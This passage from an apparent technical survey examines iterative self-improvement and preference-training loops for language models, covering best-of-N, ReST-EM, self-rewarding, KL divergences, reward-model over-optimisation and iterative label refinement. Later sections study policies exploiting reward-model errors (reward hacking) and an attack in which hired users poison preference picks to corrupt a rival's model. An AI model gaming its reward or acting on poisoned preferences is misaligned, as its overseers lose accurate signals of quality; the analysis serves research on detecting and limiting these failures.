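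|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 3 | 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 |

The KL divergence between each policy and the one before it is 1.20, and the three steps add up to 3.61. But the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is 5.24, because KL divergences don't add up like distances. A developer who checks only how far the policy moves in each round will underestimate the total drift.

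The reward grows more slowly than the KL divergence. Dong and colleagues' upper bound on the gain from best-of-N is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N}$, so over $T$ perfect rounds the bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$, while the divergence grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Three rounds raise the bound by 73% over one round and more than quadruple the divergence.

Real training falls far short of this. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-32 would equal picking the best of about $10^{15}$ samples. In Dong and colleagues' LLaMA-7B experiment, 10 to 12 rounds with N = 32 ended at a lower reward than the best of just 32 samples from the starting model, so the whole run raised the reward less than one perfect round would have. Each round used new prompts, so the policy had to generalize across prompts, and it learned only part of what the selected responses contained.

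### When answers are only right or wrong

The calculation changes with a verifier, because all correct responses get the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and training copies the accepted responses exactly, the probability of each wrong response drops to zero and that of each correct one is multiplied by $1/p$. The loop therefore reaches a fixed point after one round, whatever the starting policy, because a second round has no wrong responses to remove.

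Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, point out that this contradicts practice, where accuracy rises over several rounds and depends heavily on the starting model. The calculation assumes unlimited samples. With a limited number, some problems get no correct response, so they contribute nothing to training.

Take a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time. The chance that 32 samples include a correct answer is

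$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$$

About half of such problems drop out of the first round. If training on the other half raises the policy's success rate on the dropped problems to 5%, the chance of finding a correct answer to each in the next round is 81%. Later rounds therefore gain mainly by solving problems that earlier rounds missed.

Sampling again also helps when the policy hasn't improved, since three batches of 32 samples contain a correct answer 86% of the time, but a single batch of 96 would do the same. The advantage of separate rounds therefore has to come from what the policy learns between them. In Singh and colleagues' test of ReST-EM on MATH, this advantage was only 1.6 percentage points.

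### Retraining on what people pick

People don't always pick the highest-scoring response, and they often choose without meaning to train a model. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four pictures for each request and enlarge the one they like. Some of the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets used to train later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of loop.

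In one model of repeated selection, a generator produces $K$ samples, a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the next generator trains on the picks. With two samples, this selection rule is the Bradley-Terry model. No response can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round, so a small $K$ limits how quickly the generator changes. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. After $t$ rounds, the generator is the best policy for the penalised RLHF objective with beta equal to $1/t$. A moving DPO reference produces the same kind of accumulation over rounds.

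For the four responses about the sky, ten such rounds give A a probability of 70.5%, the same as a beta of 0.1 did. Two rounds of best-of-4 would give it 99.0%. Selection by people is much weaker here because they choose A over B only 52% of the time, while best-of-4 always keeps the response with the top score.

The central result concerns the average of $e^{r}$, which rises in every round by an amount that depends on its variance:

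$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. In the example with $K = 4$, the average starts at 1.93 and the first round adds at least 0.07. Since the average can't exceed $e^{0.9}$, or 2.46, the gains must approach zero, which requires the variance to approach zero too. In the limit, every response has the maximum reward.

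Responses can stay varied even as the variance in their reward vanishes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the starting model gives some probability to the top-scoring responses, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those responses, in their original proportions. The loop therefore keeps every correct solution when a verifier scores them all equally, but keeps only one response when a reward model prefers it to all others.

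The second prediction doesn't match the mathematics experiments, in which entropy fell sharply. The proof assumes a fixed reward, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Training on a limited number of samples is enough to break the last assumption. If one method accounts for 10% of a problem's correct solutions, a training set of ten solutions leaves it out 35% of the time. The next policy will then probably use it less, which makes the next training set even more likely to miss it.

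### Mixing in reference data

Suppose that each round trains on a mixture of picked samples and samples from a reference distribution, which could be real data or the starting model:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t^{\text{picked}}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the number of picked samples for each reference sample. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value and that the KL divergence from the reference is at most $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. This bound requires $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, so picked samples must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter when $K = 4$.

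Few language-model loops meet this condition. ReST-EM uses no reference data, and ReST generated 100 translations for every source sentence. For any $\lambda$, mixing in reference data gives a weaker guarantee that each response keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, or at least half when there are equal amounts of both kinds of data.

Mixing in reference responses also preserves the bad ones. If half of the reference responses are wrong, a policy trained on an equal mixture of reference and generated responses will still be wrong at least a quarter of the time. ReST reduces this problem by applying the same filter to human-written and generated examples.

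In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, an image model generated 50,000 pictures in each of ten rounds and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward didn't specify a class, the proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in two real pictures for each generated one kept the classes roughly balanced, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

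### Alternating between conflicting preferences

Reference data isn't the only way to keep variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, used the same model of picking but with two rewards. Each pick follows the first reward with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. With many candidates per pick, a round changes the policy as follows:

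$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

They prove that the policy can settle into a stable mixture of responses that are nearly the best under one reward or the other. If each reward rates the other's favourites lower by a margin $g$, and $\kappa = e^{-g}$, the long-run share $a$ of the first group satisfies

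$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa}$$

With $q$ at one half and a margin of 3, the share lies between 47% and 53%. With a margin of 1, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, the share can be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

The proof also assumes that every response outside the two groups loses probability in every round, which rules out good compromises. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores $m$ on both. If the first two start out equally common and the loop alternates evenly, the third dies out when $m$ is below 0.62 and takes over when $m$ is above it. Multiplying all the scores by five raises the threshold to 0.86. In a simulation with two-dimensional points by Falahati and colleagues, the mixture similarly merged into a compromise once the locations where the two rewards peaked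 were less than about 2 units apart.

Whether a developer should want the mixture depends on which preferences are being mixed. Two writing styles can both be worth keeping. However, a policy that is helpful but unsafe half the time, and safe but unhelpful the other half, is worse than one that always finds a decent compromise.

The CIFAR-10 results show that the less common preference is easily lost. With two target classes and $q = 0.3$, a policy that kept both classes in proportion would have a class entropy of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.036, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. At $q = 0.5$, the entropy was 1.098.

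In one test, the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B went through 30 rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each on responses selected from a set of 500. Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse on the other measure, while alternating between them kept both scores competitive. With alternation, about 60% of the two-word sequences in the model's output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with either reward alone. Perplexity on held-out text still got worse, but by less than with a single reward. No run averaged the two scores, so the test doesn't show that alternating is better than averaging.

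### How limited data sets a range of useful difficulty

Liu and colleagues replace unlimited samples with $n$ problems per round, one answer to each, and a verifier that makes no mistakes. If the policy's accuracy is $x_t$, about $n x_t$ answers pass. Without two smaller corrections, their guarantee for the next round is

$$x_{t+1} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{C}{\sqrt{n\,x_t}}$$

where $C$ grows with the number of different models that training could produce. A better policy supplies more accepted answers, which improve the next policy further.

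For example, with $C = 10$ and $n = 2{,}500$, a policy that starts at 10% accuracy is guaranteed to reach 37% after one round, then 67%, 76% and 77%, where the guarantee levels off. A policy that starts at 4% has only 100 accepted answers, too few for the formula to guarantee anything. One that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 79%, so the formula doesn't rule out a decline. The guarantee rises from round to round only for starting accuracies between about 4% and 77%. Using four times as many problems widens this range to between 1% and 89%.

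These are only minimum values, and they are weak for realistic values of $C$. If training could set even a million independent yes-or-no choices, $C$ would be at least 1,177, and the formula would guarantee a steady rise only with more than nine million problems per round. The paper's experiments used a few thousand at most. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of models is much smaller than such a count suggests.

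Another assumption is that nearly all problems have a success rate of at least some fixed fraction of the average. Problems below that threshold lower the ceiling on accuracy, which fits the finding that ReST-EM improved least on problems its base model rarely solved.

The experiments support the idea that moderate difficulty works best. The table gives accuracy before and after three rounds on GSM8K and on an easy subset of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated school-level problems.

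| | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | DeepMind Mathematics, before | DeepMind Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% | 5.6% | 37.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4% | 13.6% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | 20.2% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 30.7% | 85.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Accuracy fell for the two weakest models on GSM8K and for the strongest model on the easy problems, and rose in all other cases. The results also depended on the amount of data. Qwen3-8B gained 3.2 points on GSM8K with 2,400 problems per round but lost 4.1 points with 600. Allowing up to 16 attempts per problem and keeping the first correct one raised the gain to 5.3 points.

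The GSM8K scores are very low for these models because the prompts told them to give only the final answer. The loop therefore trained them to answer without written steps, while ReST-EM and similar methods train written reasoning. The effect of difficulty may well carry over to those methods, but the size of the gains probably doesn't.

### From easy problems to hard ones

If moderate difficulty is best, a developer could start with easy problems and move on to harder ones as the policy improves. Liu and colleagues compare this curriculum with training on the same mixture of difficulties in every round. They prove that the curriculum guarantees a higher minimum accuracy if each round has enough problems, the starting policy is good enough, and the steps in difficulty are neither too small nor too large. This doesn't prove that the curriculum's actual accuracy will be higher, because either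 method could exceed its minimum.

The proof also assumes much of what a curriculum has to achieve. It requires the ratio between a policy's accuracy on one level and on the next to stay within fixed limits for every policy that training might produce. For example, if a policy is never more than twice as accurate on easy problems as on medium ones, then raising its accuracy on easy problems to 80% guarantees at least 40% on medium ones. In practice, a policy may learn the easy problems without getting any better at the others.

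The tests used Qwen3-8B on ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics, each with easy, medium and hard versions. For nine of the ten, a partial curriculum did better than a complete one. On sums with many terms, a partial curriculum that took 87% of each round's problems from one level and the rest from the other two scored 17.1 points higher than the fixed mixture, while the complete curriculum scored 10.6 points higher. On finding the nearest whole-number root, the complete curriculum ended 6.6 points below the fixed mixture. Even the best curriculum gained less than four points on seven of the ten types, although the tests had already left out types on which the schedule made little difference.

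### What a self-rewarding loop can guarantee

A policy that scores its own responses has no verifier to bring in new information. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, nevertheless prove a guarantee for such a loop, using a DPO-like loss and the previous policy as the reference in each round. The reward is the policy's own log-probability for the response. With perfect training, each round then gives

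$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Likely responses become more likely, whether or not they are right. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With beta at 1, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%.

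The guarantee concerns this growth in confidence. It limits the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite response a probability of no more than $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, with $n$ samples per round, the limit after $T$ rounds is proportional to

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

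Here $\kappa_0$ is large when the starting policy gives low probability to its most likely responses, $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the loop gives to its most likely response to any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely response and the next most likely one.

The second term, $B_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but it is never larger than the first term, even after a single round, so further rounds can at most halve the limit. This is because $c$ covers the starting policy as well as the later ones, and $\kappa_0$ is an average of the inverse of probabilities that are all at least $c$, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{c}$. Fu and colleagues take the exponential shrinkage to explain why self-rewarding works, since the loop overcomes a poor start. But a very unsure starting policy makes $c$ small, and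 the first term then stays large however many rounds follow.

Long responses make the limit even weaker. If the favourite response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003 and $1/\sqrt{c}$ is about 194. The closest rival may differ by only one word, which would make $\gamma$ very small.

The theorem also doesn't cover the best-known self-rewarding experiments. Yuan and colleagues prompted the policy to judge responses, and a judge of this kind can score an unlikely response above a likely one. Becoming more confident can still improve a model's accuracy when its most likely answer is right more often than a random sample, which is also why majority voting helps. But greater confidence can't correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong.

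### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aim at the same policy

With a verifier, a perfect round produces the target distribution $p(y \mid x)$ from ReST-EM's expectation step, which is the starting policy with its wrong responses removed. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is minus the log of the starting success rate. The divergence is 0.69 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 3.9 for one it solves 2% of the time.

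Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the divergence from this target to the policy in training:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Accepted samples from the starting policy are samples from $p$, so the SFT loss on them estimates the first term. This divergence, from $p$ to the policy, is called the forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a verifier and a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, from the policy to a slightly softened version of $p$ that approaches $p$ as beta approaches zero.

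A policy that matched the target exactly would satisfy both methods, but real training leaves errors. Forward KL penalises lost variety more heavily, while reverse KL penalises mistakes more heavily. Suppose the target gives two correct solutions equal probability. A policy that always writes the first has an infinite forward KL, because it never writes the second, but a reverse KL of only 0.69. A policy that writes each solution 40% of the time and makes mistakes in the other 20% has a forward KL of 0.22 but an infinite reverse KL, because the target gives those mistakes zero probability.

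RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO, which seems to contradict this, since RAFT++ also trains on correct responses. The explanation is probably the source of the samples. When they come from the current policy at every update, the same filtered loss no longer refers to the starting policy, and each update only raises the current success rate. The update doesn't preserve the original proportions of correct answers, and in a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, common correct answers become more likely relative to rare ones. Refreshing the samples more often therefore helps the policy find correct answers but preserves less variety. A loop that refreshes once per round falls between the two cases. Each round preserves the variety of the previous policy, along with any gaps that earlier rounds left.

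### Keeping the starting policy in the target

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the original target while sampling from the current policy. Their method, α-DPG, gives each response the reward

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

and then subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to forward KL, and values close to 1 approach reverse KL. Wrong responses always get −1. If the policy produces a correct solution only a hundredth as often as the target does, the solution gets the maximum reward of 10 with $\alpha$ at 0.25, but about 0.005 with $\alpha$ at 0.999, almost the same as any other correct solution. A low $\alpha$ therefore makes the policy recover correct solutions that it has nearly stopped writing, provided that it still samples them occasionally.

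They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and tested it on 200 held-out theorems. The starting model proved 55.3% of the theorems in one attempt on average, and 86.5% in at least one of 256 attempts. GRPO without a KL penalty raised the single-attempt rate to 70.0% but lowered the 256-attempt rate to 81.0%, and the starting model caught up with it at about 16 attempts. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, α-DPG proved 88.5% in 256 attempts, the most of any method they tested, and also beat the starting model on a single attempt. With $\alpha$ near 1, it performed much like GRPO.

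Each theorem counts for half a percentage point on this test. GRPO lost 11 theorems that the starting model could prove within 256 attempts, while α-DPG gained four, so the evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain. A simpler remedy, GRPO with a strong KL penalty, came close to α-DPG, reaching 60.7% in one attempt and 87.0% in 256. The experiments covered only one task and one starting model. Training was unstable at low values of $\alpha$ without the cap on the reward.

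## What happens when the scorer is wrong?

Most of the calculations for repeated rounds assume that the score measures what the developer wants, but a reward model only estimates this. Picking the highest-scoring responses favours those that the reward model has overrated. The next policy, trained on these responses, writes more like them, and the reward model overrates those too. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

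### Selecting on quality plus error

Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best of eight responses then has an average score of 2.01. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. When quality and error both average zero, it is

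$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the selected response has an average quality of 1.01, and the other 1.01 of its average score is error. With a perfect scorer, the selected response would have an average quality of 1.42.

Whether the next policy inherits a scoring error depends on the error's source. A tired labeller's random slip affects only one rating, so the policy can't learn to reproduce it. But a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and its errors often correlate with features of the text, such as length or repetition. Training on the responses it selects makes those features more common in the next policy's output.

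If training copies the selected responses perfectly and the scorer stays fixed, three rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to one round of best-of-512. The average score rises to 4.30, and half of that is still error. True quality has more than doubled since the first round, so errors like these slow progress but don't reverse it.

Quality declines only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose that 99% of responses are scored accurately and have a quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% repeat impressive phrases and get a score of 1, although their quality is 0.

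| Rounds of best-of-8 | Average score | Average quality | Share of flawed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99.4% |

The first round clearly improves quality, although it makes the flaw nearly eight times as common. The second round undoes almost all of that gain, while the score keeps rising.

### How quality rises and falls with optimisation

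Measuring this effect with human labels would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, called it the gold reward model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

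The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

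The best-of-N formula also describes a loop with perfect training and a fixed reward model. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the gold score rises from 0.74 after one round of best-of-8 to 0.83 after two, then falls to 0.72 after three, even though every round uses the same procedure.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies started out better, so they gained less from optimisation, but they didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones.

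With PPO, the KL penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the second formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and each round has a new reward model, the total is

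$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, so retraining reduces the loss from the $\beta$ term. It doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, which Gao and colleagues associate with ordinary noise. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances of the rounds. The second assumption fails for perfect best-of-8 rounds, where three steps of 1.10 give a total of 2.29, not 3.29.

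### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with SLiC and IPO, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios, and tried seven values of beta for each. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

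As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint usually did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape found for best-of-N, fit about as well as the formula. The experiments therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

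Training statistics gave developers little warning of the decline. For DPO, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs both had little relation to the win rate. Penalizing length didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long responses.

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to responses that are never compared in the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and one labeller prefers A while another prefers B. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy also makes them equally likely. A policy that gives each 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% and the other 99% to an untested response. Iterative DPO would sample that response in the next round and have it compared, but this helps only if the scorer judges it correctly.

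### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Gulcehre and colleagues had proposed retraining ReST's reward model on new human ratings after each Grow step. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this idea in simulation, using PPO to train the policy. They took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, and ran four rounds:

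1. The latest policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with seven billion parameters picked the better response.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the comparisons.
4. They optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

Every 300 steps, they used both reward models to score the policy's responses to 2,000 separate instructions. They varied three parts of the loop and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

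| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward to optimise | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | SFT model, previous policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | The SFT model worked best |

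Repeating the process reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, all the methods that restarted from the SFT model kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. For most methods, improvements were small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

Pooling had its largest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, it provided 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods provided 1,000. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so the amount of data probably mattered more than the mix of old and new. But with pooling, each reward model takes longer to train than the last.

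Combining reward models worked less well than pooling. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million, taking the mean or the minimum score worked substantially better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require every earlier reward model to score each response during training.

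Average scores also missed some of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round. Errors among the highest scores matter most because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring outputs.

### Which starting points failed to recover

A better reward model didn't repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy. Policies that restarted from the SFT model each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved in every round.

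The blended starting point was

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ sets how much of the previous round to keep. This method improved steadily on average, but it couldn't rescue the runs that had over-optimised most. It did better with the larger reward model.

Continuing from the previous policy did no visible harm to iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow*, where beta was 0.1 and the reference model stayed fixed. In the simulation, Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, and in the runs that didn't restart, they measured the penalty from each round's new starting point. A weak penalty with a moving reference leaves much more room for drift, so the simulation doesn't show that continuing from the previous policy always fails.

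### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

The simulated labeller in those experiments was always right by definition. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the supervisor makes mistakes both when writing demonstrations and when comparing responses.

A small language model served as the supervisor. After fine-tuning on correct solutions to half of the training problems, it wrote demonstrations for the other half, and a second version learned to compare responses. A larger model was then fine-tuned on the flawed demonstrations and trained with several rounds of DPO on the flawed comparisons. The tasks were GSM8K mathematics problems, database queries from the BIRD dataset, and SaferPaca, a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the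 model should refuse. The models ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters.

After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model made fewer mistakes than its supervisor on every task. DPO with flawed comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. With perfect comparisons, DPO improved the same model, especially at low beta. With flawed comparisons, a low beta led to over-optimisation, while a high beta kept the policy too close to the SFT model to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations.

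Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
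4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the supervisor's most confident choices.
5. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the updated dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it has memorised from its own training prompts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. IPO, cDPO and rDPO are variants of DPO, and the last two are designed for noisy labels.

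| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO on new responses and existing demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR also beat DPO on the other two tasks and on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. The variants for noisy labels probably helped little because they assume mistakes are random, while a weak supervisor repeatedly gets the same kinds of problem wrong.

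In the fifth row, DPO uses the same type of comparison as ILR, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain ILR's lead. Two other differences remain. ILR imitates the winning response instead of contrasting it with the loser, and it restarts from the pre-trained model in every round. None of the variants combined DPO with a restart, which helped most in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues say that the dataset improves as long as the supervisor picks the better response more than half the time. The actual threshold depends on the new responses. Let $u$ be the share of prompts for which the demonstration is wrong and the new response right, $v$ the share for which the reverse is true, and $a$ the supervisor's accuracy on both groups. If every winning response replaces the loser, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

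$$a\,u - (1-a)\,v$$

If $u$ is 20% and $v$ is 10%, a supervisor with 60% accuracy raises the share by 8 points. If $u$ is 10% and $v$ is 20%, the same supervisor lowers it by 2 points. The comparisons therefore matter most when the new responses are no better than the old ones. In the experiments, replacing demonstrations without any comparison lowered performance on every task.

A smaller study used human supervisors, who had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One supervisor described a random forest, a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, ILR improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. The results most resembled those with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests the supervisors could recognise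 good answers they had no time to write.

### When some of the people picking are hostile

People can also corrupt a scorer on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends Ferbach and colleagues' model of retraining on the outputs people pick. It considers a company that recruits users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences.

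If a share $\varphi$ of picks follows the attackers' reward $\tilde r$ and the rest follow the true reward $r$, the policy changes in the same way as when a loop alternates between two preferences. With many candidates per pick, the average of $e^r$ changes in one round by

$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]} \;+\; \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

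The first term is never negative. If the two rewards are positively correlated, the second term isn't negative either, and the loop still improves. If they are negatively correlated, the outcome depends on the number of attackers and how strongly they choose.

In the example about the sky, suppose A, B, C and D start out equally likely. Attackers whose preferences are as weak as those of honest users, but reversed, must make 46% of the picks to cancel the first round's gain. Attackers who always choose D need to make only 14%, because honest users' preferences are so weak in this example.

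Wei and Zhang tested attacks on a model that generated CIFAR-10 pictures. The simulated users preferred aeroplanes, then cars, and so on through the ten classes, with rewards from 10 down to 1. An attack that flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the preference labels pushed the model over several rounds towards the classes the users liked least. Flipping 20% at random did less damage, though the results varied between runs.

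After one round, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted attack. An even mixture of the classes would score 5.5, so the attack cancelled nearly all the gain that honest picks would have produced. Mixing in real pictures brought the classes closer to their original proportions but didn't restore the users' preferences.

The attackers in this test could collect honest preferences from similar users, train their own reward model on them, and choose how many labels to flip. Attackers without these advantages would probably do less damage.

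### What inspecting the selected data can catch

The RAFT and ReST papers both argue that their methods make reward hacking easier to spot. A developer can read the selected responses before the policy learns from them. This is harder with PPO, which updates the policy as soon as each batch has scores.

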